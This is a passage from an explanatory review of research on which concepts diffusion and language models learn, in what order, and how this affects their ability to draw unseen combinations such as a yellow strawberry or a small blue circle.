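# Which abstract concepts generative models learn from their training data, and how this bears on compositional generalisation

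## Concepts, generative models and new combinations

A generative model is a computer program that trains on a large collection of data, such as pictures or text, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Image generators and chatbots are both generative models. Pictures in the training data differ in the colour and shape of the objects they show, and texts differ in topic and grammar. A useful model has to learn at least some of these properties and combine them in ways not found in the data, since no collection of pictures contains every object in every colour. Researchers who study compositional generalisation ask when models can do this and when they fail.

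*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) shows that PixArt-α, a text-to-image model from 2023, produced a red strawberry when prompted for a "yellow strawberry". The model can evidently draw strawberries, and it can handle yellow as well. When Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested nine image models on colour words in *GenColorBench*, PixArt-α was among the best three on basic colours, a group that includes yellow. So the model could produce both concepts but failed to combine them, probably because its training data hardly ever included strawberries that weren't red.

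PixArt-α is an old model, but newer ones have the same fault. All nine models that Butt and colleagues tested did much worse on the colours of animals, fruits and vegetables than on those of clothes, vehicles and furniture, which can be any colour. *TexTailor* (2026) includes a case in which Qwen-Image, a newer model, fails on "A blue cloud and a white sky". For *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), Lei, Pu and colleagues wrote 1,092 scenarios in which the prompt breaks a familiar rule about the world. Every model they tested, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, scored lower on these than on matching ordinary prompts, although the best commercial models held up better than the open ones. Because broken rules also test reasoning, Lei and colleagues ran a separate check that only paired things that seldom occur together, and scores fell there too.

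### How the models are trained

A conditional diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. The word "conditional" means that the network receives a description of the picture along with the picture itself. At each training step the program takes an image x₀ with its description V, picks a random time t between 0 and T, and mixes in random Gaussian noise ε, a little if t is small and a great deal if t is large. The network gets the noisy image xₜ, the time and the description, and outputs a guess at the noise. The training objective, as Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, use it, is the average squared error of that guess:

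L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, V)‖²

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, which the training program repeatedly adjusts in the direction that lowers L. To make a new picture, one starts with pure noise, gives the network a description, and removes the noise it predicts in many small steps. In a text-to-image model, the description is a list of numbers that another network, the text encoder, computes from the prompt.

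A next-token language model learns to continue text. A program first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the tokens up to some point and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ over a very large body of text to lower the objective −Σ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), which is small when the network gives high probability to the tokens that came next. To generate text, one picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. The prompt is the text that the model continues.

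Neither formula has a term for colour or grammar. Representing a concept helps a network in training only to the extent that it improves the network's predictions of noise or tokens, and the network can also do well on its training data by storing what each familiar kind of example looks like. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network represents colour separately from the things that have colours.

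### Concepts, classes and capabilities

Most of the vocabulary comes from Okawa and colleagues and Park and colleagues. It can be explained using pictures of a single object that is either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small.

A *concept* is a property that varies across the data and could in principle be changed on its own. The concepts in the example are shape, colour and size, each with two values. A *concept class* is the set of all examples that share chosen values of some concepts. Small blue circles form a class, and so do blue circles of any size. The object's position in the frame can vary in both classes, so each class covers many different pictures. Fixing all three concepts gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes.

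*Concept space* is a coordinate system with one axis per concept, and in the example the eight classes sit at the corners of a cube. Park and colleagues define it through the process that creates the data. A vector z lists the concept values, a function G turns z into a picture, and one can recover z from the picture. They also assume that the concepts vary independently, P(z) = ∏ P(zᵢ), so an object's colour gives no information about its shape. Photographs of fruit violate this assumption. The space is useful for plotting a model's outputs at intervals during training. If the images it generates for a small blue circle become small long before they become blue, their path runs first along the size axis and then along the colour axis.

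*Concept distance* is the number of concept values in which two classes differ. Small blue circles are at distance 2 from large red circles, and small blue triangles are at distance 3. Okawa and colleagues offer this measure only as a baseline, because it counts changes of colour and shape equally, though one may be much harder for a network than the other.

A *capability* is the ability to change one concept in an output while leaving the others unchanged. Park and colleagues define a model as having the capability to alter colour if, for any class in its training data, it can produce the class that differs only in colour. The definition does not specify how to obtain the output. Researchers can use an ordinary prompt or alter the network's internal state, and the two methods do not always give the same result.

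*Compositional generalisation* means producing correct outputs for new combinations of concept values seen in training. A model trained on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles generalises compositionally if it draws a small blue circle on request. Okawa and colleagues use a looser formal condition, which requires only that the requested class be at distance 1 or more from every training class. Read literally, this condition also covers a request for a green circle when the training data contained no green, which is a different and usually harder task.

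### New combinations and new values

*Extrapolation* means producing correct outputs for concept values outside the range in the training data. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how far it differs from recombination. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple 64 × 64 pixel images. To study size, they trained on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, then tested radii between those values, such as 12.5, and radii outside the range, down to 1 and up to 30. They studied position, rotation and the number of objects in the same way, with one concept per model. The figures are percentages of correct images, averaged over three training runs (ten for rotation). The last column gives the standard deviation between runs.

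| Concept | Values in training | Values in between | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 | 96.8 | 51.5 ± 7.5 |
| Position | 100 | 97.4 | 29.7 ± 16.8 |
| Rotation | 100 | 100 | 68.0 ± 28.9 |
| Number of objects | 100 | – | 52.5 ± 34.5 |

The averages in the last column combine successes and failures. For size, the models extrapolated to radii up to about 4 pixels above the training range and 2 below it, but failed beyond that. The rotation figure averages ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Four extrapolated to every angle, three had middling results, and three did very badly at the angles farthest from training. Rotation also had an advantage because the network received the angle as a sine and a cosine, so 359° and 1° were nearly identical inputs and no test angle was more than 45° from a training angle.

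Sethi and colleagues also trained models on position and size together, using 75% of the possible combinations. On the withheld combinations of familiar values, these models got position right in 100% of images and size in 99.7%. When the requested size fell outside the training range, accuracy on size dropped to 21.8%. When the position fell outside it, accuracy on position was 3.7%, and accuracy on size fell to 8.9% even though the requested sizes were familiar. The networks therefore recombined familiar values almost perfectly but extrapolated very poorly, a difference that a single score for "generalisation" would hide. Not every pair of concepts recombined this well.

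A yellow strawberry is at most a new combination, since yellow things are common in any large collection of photographs. Failure to draw one is therefore more puzzling than failure to draw a circle of unfamiliar size. Some requests are harder to classify. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, found that diffusion models could sometimes, but not always, produce scenes with more objects than any training scene. By the definitions above this is extrapolation, because the number of objects is new, although it can look like mere combination because each object is familiar. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) treats interpolation, which means producing in-between values, separately from composition, and notes that earlier formal work on composition had left out both interpolation and extrapolation.

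### The coloured-shapes testbed

Outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial model's training images include a few yellow strawberries, and the datasets are so large that the companies may not know either. With a small artificial dataset, researchers know exactly what the model has seen. Park and colleagues' version uses 32 × 32 pixel images, each showing one circle at a random position, with 2,048 images per class. They train a small diffusion model on three classes (large red, large blue and small red circles) and withhold the fourth, small blue circles, for the test.

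Large red and large blue circles differ only in colour, so a model can learn from them what a change of colour does to a picture. It can learn the effect of size in the same way from large red and small red circles. A model that has learned both changes separately can combine them to produce a small blue circle. One that has only stored the three kinds of picture cannot, though it may fit the training data equally well. Okawa and colleagues had used the same logic with three concepts and images of 28 × 28 pixels. Their training classes were large red circles and three others that each differed from these in one concept. Of the four classes left for testing, small blue triangles are the farthest, at distance 2 from the nearest training class.

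Instead of a written prompt, the model gets an exact label, a short list of numbers that gives the value of each concept. Okawa and colleagues chose this because a text-to-image model can also fail if its text encoder does not keep "blue" and "triangle" apart. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports an experiment on coloured shapes that replaced exact labels with text embeddings from CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. The diffusion model recombined concepts less well, and worse still when the descriptions left concepts out. In a related experiment, a typical error was to draw a big red triangle, a nearby class in the training data, when the label called for a big blue one. Results from the testbed therefore show what a network can learn from clean descriptions, and somewhat overstate how well it would do with web captions,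 which are seldom clean.

Researchers grade the generated images automatically. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one concept's value from an image (or, in other studies, from a model's internal state). Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images per requested class and counted an image as correct only if the probes for shape, colour and size all gave the requested value. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. Their probes made no errors on real images from the dataset, but they are less reliable on unusual outputs, because a probe trained only on red and blue has no correct label for a purple blob. Sethi and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the pixels directly. For a circle, they computed the radius from its area and required a 90% overlap with the correct shape.

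Grading is much harder for photorealistic images. Butt and colleagues tested seven vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on simple rendered objects of known colour. The best model answered 49% of yes-or-no questions about those colours correctly. The researchers ended up measuring pixels too.

### Three questions, and what small models can answer

Park and colleagues use this setup to ask which concepts a model learns, in what order it learns them, and whether it can manipulate them. The last question is separate from the first because a model that has stored blue circles and small circles as classes may draw both well but be unable to change size without changing colour. Their main candidate for what determines the order is concept signal, which is how much the data change when the value of one concept changes.

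Okawa and colleagues compare their approach to research on mice and fruit flies, where biologists work out a mechanism in a simple animal before looking for it in people. A small model lets the experimenter decide exactly which combinations exist, change one feature of the data at a time and inspect the network throughout training. It also takes little enough compute to train many times. This matters because a researcher who had seen only one of the ten rotation runs could have concluded, depending on the run, that diffusion models extrapolate angles almost perfectly or that they cannot do it at all.

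Okawa and colleagues say explicitly that their observations do not transfer directly to large models. Both they and Sethi and colleagues repeated parts of their work on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, using concepts such as gender, smiling and hair colour. The patterns held in part. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, the model generally learned withheld classes closer to the training data first, but it learned one withheld class before the training classes themselves. They attribute this to the imbalance between men and women in the data. Sethi and colleagues also ran their single-concept tests on eight pre-trained text-to-image models. None of them followed the requested size, and the best got the number of objects right 58% of the time. These findings fit the small-scale results, but they cannot confirm the explanation because the researchers did not control what those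 models trained on.

Park and colleagues point out that real concepts are often hierarchical (a strawberry is a fruit) or relational (one thing lies on top of another), while those in their testbed are independent properties of one object. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, similarly criticise most controlled studies for showing single objects and often describing them with continuous values such as the amounts of red, green and blue. In a standard benchmark, text-to-image models score above 80% on single-object tasks but often below 50% when a prompt names several objects. The testbed has a close counterpart to the yellow strawberry but not to the blue cloud and white sky, because a model that draws only one shape never has to attach each colour to the right object.

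## Concepts that change the output more are learned first

Park and colleagues' explanation for the order of learning is that a network first picks up the concepts with the strongest *concept signal*, which are the ones that change the picture most. In terms of G, the function that turns the concept values z into a picture, Park and colleagues define the signal of the i-th concept as

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

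A concept's signal is how much the picture changes per unit change in that concept while the others stay fixed. Colour has a strong signal in a dataset whose two colours are vivid red and vivid blue, and a weak one if they are two similar purples.

The definition uses a derivative, which needs a continuous scale. There is none between a circle and a triangle, so for shape the signal has to be measured as the difference between two pictures. The definition also doesn't set a common unit for comparing colour with size, and the natural choice is the step from one class to the next. The signal of a concept also depends on the rest of the picture. A circle of radius 8 pixels covers about 200 pixels and one of radius 4 covers about 50, so the same change of colour alters four times as many pixels in the larger circle.

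### Why squared error favours a strong signal

Suppose red and blue circles are equally common, heavy noise hides the colour, and the network does not use the colour in the label. The guess that minimises squared error is then purple, the average of the two colours. For each pixel of the circle, the squared error of this guess is a quarter of the squared distance between red and blue.

Park and colleagues' strongest contrast sets red at about (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue at (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), where the numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue light. A network that always outputs the purple halfway between them has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 per pixel. A weak contrast sets them at (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which reduces that error to 0.02. A contrast four times weaker therefore leaves sixteen times less error for the network to remove by learning colour. Training moves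 the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest, so the strong contrast produces much larger changes in the weights that carry colour from the label to the picture. The same reasoning applies to a network that predicts noise. The noisy picture is a known mixture of picture and noise, so an error in predicting one implies an error in the other.

This argument is informal. Park and colleagues assume that the loss splits into separate parts for separate concepts, which they don't prove for their network. Other researchers have derived the order of learning mathematically, but for much simpler networks.

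### Testing colour and size

To test the idea, Park and colleagues made several versions of their circle dataset, with small blue circles as the withheld class. In some they changed the contrast between red and blue, and in others the difference in size between large and small circles. They measured learning speed as the inverse of the number of gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights) a model needed to reach 80% accuracy on the withheld class.

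The models learned colour faster when the colours were further apart, and size faster when the sizes were further apart. Park and colleagues also tried a range of batch sizes, learning rates and network widths, and found no qualitative change. When they added a third concept, background colour, a stronger signal for one concept mostly sped up the learning of that concept, but it also slightly changed how fast the models learned the others.

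However, the experiment can't separate the effect of signal from the effects of two other differences between the datasets. First, Park and colleagues scaled the colour variation within each class in proportion to the contrast, to keep the network's ordinary ability to interpolate and extrapolate from affecting the comparison, so the high-contrast datasets were also more varied. Second, the labels contain the colour values themselves, so at low contrast the label for red is numerically close to the label for blue. A network could therefore be slow because it hardly distinguishes the labels, rather than because the pictures hardly differ.

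*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a test of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on pictures with one circle and one square, where the colour of each shape gave a clue to the right answer. When both clues were equally reliable, the network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels. If the size difference was large enough, it did so even when the larger shape was the less reliable clue. The purple-circle argument can't explain this, because a classifier outputs a category and isn't scored on how well it draws pixels. A large feature is probably easier to pick up from the input.

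### The path to a small blue circle

Besides measuring learning speed, which is a single number per model, Park and colleagues plotted the course of learning in concept space, with colour on one axis and size on the other. They requested small blue circles at intervals during training. Each point shows the probes' average output over 32 images from each of five runs.

When size has the stronger signal, the images first become small but stay red, so the path runs towards small red circles, one of the training classes. When colour has the stronger signal, the path runs towards large blue circles instead. Park and colleagues call this *concept memorisation*. The model responds to a request for an unseen combination with something close to a training class, and the concept with the stronger signal determines which class. The path then turns suddenly. In the first case, the circles stay small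 and change from red to blue until they match the request.

When the signals are more unequal, the path comes closer to the training class before it turns, and the model takes longer to produce small blue circles. Similarly, when the colour signal was weak, images of the training classes took on the right size before the right colour. Park and colleagues also point out that the turn is not visible in the loss or accuracy curve. They regard the turn as the moment when the model becomes able to change colour and size independently, although ordinary prompts may not elicit this ability until later.

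If training stops before the turn, the model draws a small red circle when the label calls for a small blue one. It may still draw its training classes well, so a test of only familiar combinations would not reveal the problem. Park and colleagues infer that a text-to-image model could make the same mistake if its developers stop training early. This might partly explain why a model asked for a yellow strawberry draws a red one, although captions that leave out the colour can produce the same error.

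They also write that the model will learn to produce unseen combinations "given sufficient time", but their results only partly support this. In one of the runs with three concepts, where size had the strongest signal, the model still failed on two unseen combinations after 80,000 steps, four times the usual length of training.

Models do not always progress steadily towards an unseen combination of concepts. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the images with a much simpler task, in which a small network learns to reproduce a list of numbers. Each training class is a cluster of points along its own axis, and the test point combines the centres of all the clusters. Networks with several layers first moved towards the correct test point, then turned towards the cluster with the strongest signal, and only later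 came back. The effect was strongest with short lists, while with long lists progress only slowed for a while. Yang and colleagues then tested a diffusion model for the same pattern and found that its accuracy on unseen combinations did not rise steadily. Training can therefore stop at a point where the model recombines concepts worse than it did earlier.

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) predicts that diffusion models learn the broad structure of images, which varies a lot across the data, far sooner than fine detail. A model that stops training early would then make a different kind of error, getting details wrong even in familiar kinds of picture. Experiments with fully connected networks confirmed the predicted order, but convolutional U-Nets, which Park and colleagues used, learned small patches of the image quickly. A theory that ranks concepts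 by their effect on the whole image may therefore not fully explain the circle experiments.

### A formula for the curves

Park and colleagues also devised a small mathematical model that produces paths of this shape. It treats the model's position in concept space as a ball that rolls downhill on a surface whose lowest point moves. Let z_s be the position on the axis of the stronger concept and z_w the position on the axis of the weaker one, with the requested class at 1 on both. The height of the surface, which they call an energy function, is

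L = (a/2)(1 − z_s)² + (1/2a)(d(t) − z_w)²

and the ball moves according to dz/dt = −∇L. The number a depends on the gap between the two signals, and is greater than 1 in this notation. The target for the weaker concept is d(t) = 1/(1 + e^−(t − t̂)), which rises from 0 to 1 around a time t̂. (This follows the paper's verbal description. The printed formula attaches the moving target to the stronger concept, which appears to be a slip, since the ball would then never head for a training class.)

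Well before t̂, the lowest point is at z_s = 1 and z_w = 0, the training class with the stronger concept right and the weaker one wrong. The ball approaches 1 on the strong axis at a rate proportional to a. Around t̂, the lowest point moves to (1, 1) and the ball turns towards it. The pull along the weak axis is only 1/a, so a larger gap between the signals makes the last part of the path slower.

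The simulated paths closely resemble the real ones. But Park and colleagues put the drift towards a training class into the formula as the initial target, along with the time of the turn, t̂. The formula describes the curves without deriving them from the data or the network. It can't be used to forecast when a new model will turn, because t̂ would have to be known first.

### Smiling women

For a more realistic test, Park and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender and smiling as the two concepts. They used 30,000 images each of unsmiling men, smiling men and unsmiling women, and withheld smiling women. Training lasted two million steps, a hundred times as many as a standard run on circles.

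When the researchers requested smiling women, the images at first developed like those of women who weren't smiling, and the model got gender right before the smile. Later there was a turn, as with the circles, but from then on the model got worse at one concept as it improved on the other. It had not fully learned to draw smiling women when training ended. The main text says that the model learned to generalise, but the appendix says that full generalisation did not occur, which fits the results better.

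The explanation for the order is also less secure here. Park and colleagues expected gender to have the stronger signal, which seems reasonable, since it affects hair and face shape while a smile mostly affects the mouth. But they couldn't calculate either signal, because nobody knows the function that turns concepts into photographs. Unlike in the test with circles, distance between labels can't explain why gender came first, because the labels only mark categories and the two gender labels are no further apart than the two smile labels.

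Using images of faces doesn't necessarily prevent recombination either. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* reports a CelebA experiment in which a diffusion model trained on four combinations of gender, smiling and hair colour generated convincing images of blond men who weren't smiling. The comparison with Park and colleagues' model is loose, because the two models had different architectures and had to produce different combinations.

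### Variety and complexity

Yang and colleagues used a simple task in which they could vary signal and variety separately. The signal was the distance of a cluster from the origin, and the variety was the spread of points within it. When the spreads were equal, the network learned the concept with the stronger signal first. They then fixed the signals at 1 and 2 and gradually increased the spread for the concept with the weaker signal, until the network learned that concept first.

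This supports concept signal as a cause, because the effect remained when the spread was constant. It also means that signal alone doesn't determine the order, and that Park and colleagues may have overstated its effect by scaling variety along with contrast. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) similarly concludes that the order in which a diffusion model learns classes during training depends on the variance within each class, the distance of the class's centre from the origin, and how often the class appears.

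How soon a model learns a concept may also depend on the complexity of the statistics that the concept changes. According to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), these models learn simpler statistics, such as correlations between pairs of pixels, before correlations among larger groups of pixels. Suppose one concept brightens the whole picture, while another changes only patterns among three or more pixels. If the theory applies, a network could learn the first much sooner, even if both change the pixels by the same total amount. Concept signal, as Park and colleagues define it, would not predict this difference.

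### Concepts with no fixed look

Most concepts people care about don't correspond to a particular change in pixels. Park and colleagues mention an example from earlier work on large text-to-image models generating an astronaut riding a horse. As the models got larger, they got the astronaut right first, then the horse, and finally the riding. Riding may have the weakest signal, but it looks different for every rider and animal, and nobody measured its signal, so the example is only suggestive.

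Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, offer a measure that doesn't require a fixed look. They compare the smallest squared error that any denoiser could achieve without knowing a feature Y, written m_∅, with the smallest error it could achieve if it knew Y, written m_Y. Both depend on γ, the ratio of signal to noise in the picture. The two errors are connected to the information I that the noisy picture X_γ contains about the feature:

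dI(Y; X_γ)/dγ = ½[m_∅(γ) − m_Y(γ)]

Y can be anything a label can describe, such as whether the picture shows a dog. The formula thus extends the idea behind concept signal, which is that a concept matters to the extent that knowing it reduces the error.

Adding up the right-hand side over all noise levels gives the total information about the feature in a clean picture. For two equally common colours that are distinguishable in every clean picture, this total is one bit whether the contrast is vivid or faint. Contrast only affects the noise levels at which the label is useful. Total information therefore can't explain why networks learn vivid colours faster, and an explanation still needs some measure of how much the feature changes the output.

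How much a concept changes the output also depends on the representation the network works with. Many image generators produce a compressed code, which a second network turns into a picture. Pan and colleagues applied their measure to photographs from 485 categories, using pixels and three kinds of code. In pixels, information about the area an object covers became useful at higher noise levels than information about its category. With a code built on DINOv2, a network that extracts general features from images, category came first, then area, then edges. These orders describe how noise is removed from a picture, starting at high noise, not what the network learns first in training. Still, they show that the same concept can be prominent in one representation and faint in another. For a generator that works on a code, one would have to measure concept signal in the code, and the circle experiments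 don't show whether the rule would then hold.

Training speed differed greatly between these representations. With matched settings, the best FID score (a measure of image quality where lower is better) was 78.5 for pixels and 8.4 for the DINOv2 code. Pan and colleagues report that representations with more cleanly separated features also trained faster, but they don't claim that one caused the other.

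Concept signal has no direct meaning for models that output tokens. Their loss depends only on the probability given to the correct token, so it doesn't measure how far a wrong token is from the correct one. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* compares two image generators that produced coloured shapes piece by piece, one by predicting tokens and the other by predicting continuous values. They did about equally well on familiar classes (87% and 90%). On unseen classes at distance 1 from training, the token model scored 39% and the continuous one 64%, and at distance 2 they scored 6% and 47%. The type of output matters for recombination, but the comparison doesn't establish whether signal strength determines the order of learning in the token model.

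For text, the obvious substitute is how strongly a concept affects which words appear. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) breaks down the relation between contexts and the words that follow them into patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In its analysis, a model learns the patterns with the largest singular values first. A small language model trained on ordinary text did learn to separate animals from plants before it learned finer distinctions. But the analysis assumes a squared-error loss, and the paper does not prove the result for the loss language models normally use, which is based on the probability of the next token.

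Another approach uses artificial grammars, in which hidden symbols expand step by step into visible tokens. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Cagnetta and Wyart in which the signal is the correlation between hidden symbols and visible tokens. A concept can therefore have a measurable signal even though it has no appearance. A model can learn a rule once it has enough examples for this correlation to stand out from chance variation. The correlation is weaker for symbols further from the visible text, so each additional level of the grammar multiplies the data required.

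*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) also tests this on language models trained on real text. It uses counts of n-grams (short sequences of words) in the training text to predict, before training starts, when a model will learn a particular fact. On facts not used to build the predictor, the typical error was between 0.77 and 0.96 doublings of training time. Guessing the same time for every fact gave errors between 0.98 and 2.20, so the gain ranged from quite small to large. This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of signal in real text, but it covers only individual facts. A concept such as topic or tone affects words throughout a document, and counts of short sequences may not capture it.

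## The mathematics of learning order

Park and colleagues use their rolling-ball formula to describe the path to a small blue circle, but they don't derive that path. Yang and colleagues derive a similar path from the training data, using their simplified task of copying lists of numbers. They call the task *structured identity mapping* because an identity mapping is a function that returns its input unchanged.

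### A copying task

Each training example is a point with d coordinates, and the points form s clusters, one for each concept. The centre of cluster k lies on axis k, at a distance μ_k from the origin. All the clusters have the same spread, with standard deviation σ_k along axis k. The test point is the sum of all the cluster centres, so it has the full value of every concept, while each cluster centre has the full value of only one.

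With two concepts, the task corresponds closely to the coloured circles. The origin represents large red circles. Moving along the first axis changes red to blue, and moving along the second changes large to small. Large blue circles cluster around (μ₁, 0), small red circles cluster around (0, μ₂), and the test point (μ₁, μ₂) represents a small blue circle. As before, the distance μ is the signal and the spread σ is the variety within a class.

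Copying is used in place of drawing because a correct drawing preserves the concept values it was given. An image generator turns a list of concept values into a picture, and a probe then reads the values from the picture. The simplification leaves out the picture and the denoising process. It also puts the signal in both the input and the output, whereas Park and colleagues define signal purely as a change in the picture.

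### One layer

The simplest network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, so output k is the sum of w_ki x_i over all the coordinates i. Perfect copying requires a 1 in every diagonal position that belongs to a concept and no influence of one concept on another. Yang and colleagues use the squared error between output and input as the loss and assume very small training steps. Each diagonal weight then changes at the rate

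dw_kk/dt = a_k(1 − w_kk), where a_k = σ_k² + μ_k²/s

The number a_k is the average of x_k² over the training data. Every cluster contributes σ_k² to this average, but only cluster k contributes μ_k², and it holds just 1/s of the points. If a coordinate is usually large, a wrong weight on it causes a large error, and training corrects it quickly. When the weights start near zero, the solution for the test point is

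output_k(t) = μ_k[1 − exp(−a_k t)]

plus a small remainder from the initial weights, which dies away exponentially.

Suppose colour has a signal of 1, size has a signal of 2, and both have a spread of 0.05. The rates are a₁ = 0.0025 + 1/2 ≈ 0.50 for colour and a₂ = 0.0025 + 4/2 ≈ 2.00 for size. An output reaches 80% of its target when exp(−a_k t) = 0.2, or t = 1.61/a_k, which is t ≈ 3.2 for colour and t ≈ 0.8 for size. Doubling the signal makes learning about four times as fast because the signal is squared in the formula.

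At t = 0.8, the colour output has covered only a third of the distance to its target. The network's output is about (0.33, 1.6), which is nearer to the small red circles at (0, 2) than to the small blue circle at (1, 2). So the path bends towards a training class, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments. This network cannot store a class, since it only multiplies its input by a matrix. A difference in learning speed between two concepts can therefore look like memorisation in concept space.

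The formula also explains why learning slows towards the end. Reaching 99% of the target takes almost three times as long as reaching 80%.

It also explains why combinations of many concepts are learned late. At time t, the squared error on a combination is the sum of μ_k² exp(−2a_k t) over the concepts it contains. Each additional concept increases this error, so the network can never copy a combination more accurately than any part of it. Yang and colleagues observed this ordering in a nonlinear network trained on four concepts. Consistent with this, Okawa and colleagues found that diffusion models generally learn withheld classes close to the training data before more distant ones.

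### Variety as a second driver

The rate depends on both the signal and σ_k², so a concept with a weak signal can be learned faster than one with a stronger signal if the weaker one varies enough. The table applies the formula to four cases, with time in the same arbitrary units as before.

| Signal μ (colour, size) | Spread σ (colour, size) | Rate a (colour, size) | 80% of colour | 80% of size |
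|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 2.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 | 1.3, 0.05 | 2.19, 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1.2 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.72 | 3.20 | 2.23 |
| 1, 1.2 | 0.5, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.72 | 2.15 | 2.23 |

In the second row, the network learns colour first even though its signal is half as strong. The order changes once the spread of colour passes about 1.23. But a spread that large almost removes the distinction between familiar and unseen combinations. With σ₁ = 1.3, more than a fifth of the points in the cluster of small red circles are at least as blue as the test point. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a spread about as large as the signal makes the test point nearly part of the training data.

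The last row avoids most of this problem because the two signals are closer together. A spread of 0.5 is enough to reverse the order, and only about 2% of the small red circles are as blue as the test point. With two concepts, a spread smaller than the concept's own signal can reverse the order only if the stronger signal is less than about 1.7 times the weaker. With more concepts, variety has a larger effect, because each cluster makes up a smaller share of the data while all of them still contribute spread. For signals of 1 and 2 among ten concepts, a spread of about 0.55 would be enough to reverse the order.

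### Why two layers can take a detour

In the one-layer solution, the outputs approach their targets steadily once the effect of the initial weights is negligible. It therefore can't explain the detour that networks with several layers sometimes take on the way to the test point. For this, Yang and colleagues analysed a network that multiplies its input by a matrix Uᵀ and then by U, so that W = UUᵀ. The output is still a linear function of the input, but training now adjusts U, and the entries of W affect one another. For two different concepts i and j, the off-diagonal entry changes at the rate

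dw_ij/dt = w_ij(a_i + a_j) − ½w_ij[w_ii(3a_i + a_j) + w_jj(3a_j + a_i)] − N_ij

The first term makes the entry grow, and the second suppresses it. The third, N_ij, combines the effects of other off-diagonal entries and usually stays small. For a diagonal entry, the first two terms reduce to 2a_k w_kk(1 − w_kk), which produces an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to the weight's current value.

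If the diagonal weights in the first example start at 0.001 and the off-diagonal entries are negligible, size reaches 80% at about t = 2.1, when colour is still below 1%. Colour reaches 80% at about t = 8.3. In the one-layer network, colour was already a third of the way to its target when size reached 80%, so the second layer makes the network learn the two concepts in separate stages.

The detour comes from the off-diagonal entries. A positive w₁₂ makes colour depend on size, so the smaller the requested circle, the bluer the output. This is wrong for the small red circles in the training data but happens to be right for the small blue circle in the test. Early in training, all the weights are tiny, so suppression is negligible and w₁₂ grows, which makes the network appear to be learning the new combination.

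As the network learns size, the second term catches up with the first. In the example, the leak begins to shrink when w₂₂ reaches about 0.77. It then shrinks at a rate of up to about 0.75, half the difference between a₂ and a₁, while colour's weight w₁₁ remains small. The output turns back towards red because w₁₁ has hardly grown, and it moves towards blue again only when w₁₁ increases.

The test loss on the new combination therefore falls, rises and falls again. Yang and colleagues call this *swing-by dynamics*. The training loss falls throughout, so it shows no sign of the reversal.

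Each leak starts with a random sign. A negative leak pushes the output away from the test point, so it produces no false progress. With two or three concepts, most leaks can easily be positive by chance, whereas with many concepts they tend to cancel out. In a wide network, random initialisation also makes the off-diagonal entries small compared with the diagonal ones. Both effects help explain why the detour was strongest for short lists of numbers.

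With more than two concepts, the test loss can reverse several times. Yang and colleagues produced three separate falls in loss with three concepts and four falls with four concepts, but they had to choose the signals carefully and search for suitable random seeds, so repeated reversals are probably rare in ordinary training.

### When a weak concept never recovers

A leak can also permanently prevent a network from learning a concept. In a run with three concepts, with signals of 0.7, 1.7 and 3, the network learned the two stronger concepts but never the weakest. The test loss settled above zero, and the output stayed at a point that combined only two of the three concepts.

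This may happen because the leak between the weakest and strongest concepts initially grows nearly ten times as fast as the weakest concept's own weight, at a rate of a₁ + a₃ ≈ 3.2 compared with 2a₁ ≈ 0.33. If the leak becomes large before suppression sets in, it pushes the concept's own weight down. If that weight gets close to zero, it then grows very slowly.

Yang and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming small initial weights and sufficiently different signals. A similar trap might explain why one of Park and colleagues' three-concept models still failed on some unseen combinations after very long training, but this is a guess.

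### The check in a diffusion model

Yang and colleagues looked for the same detour in diffusion models trained on coloured circles. When they requested the withheld small blue circles, the squared distance between the requested concept values and those in the generated images fell, rose and fell again. Progress also slowed roughly exponentially, as the one-layer formula predicts.

These results support the description more than the mechanism. The researchers did not look inside the diffusion model for leaks that grow and then shrink, and other processes could produce a similar curve. The work is also not an independent replication of the circle experiments, because it uses nearly the same setup and shares four authors with Park and colleagues' paper.

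### The earlier theory of deep linear networks

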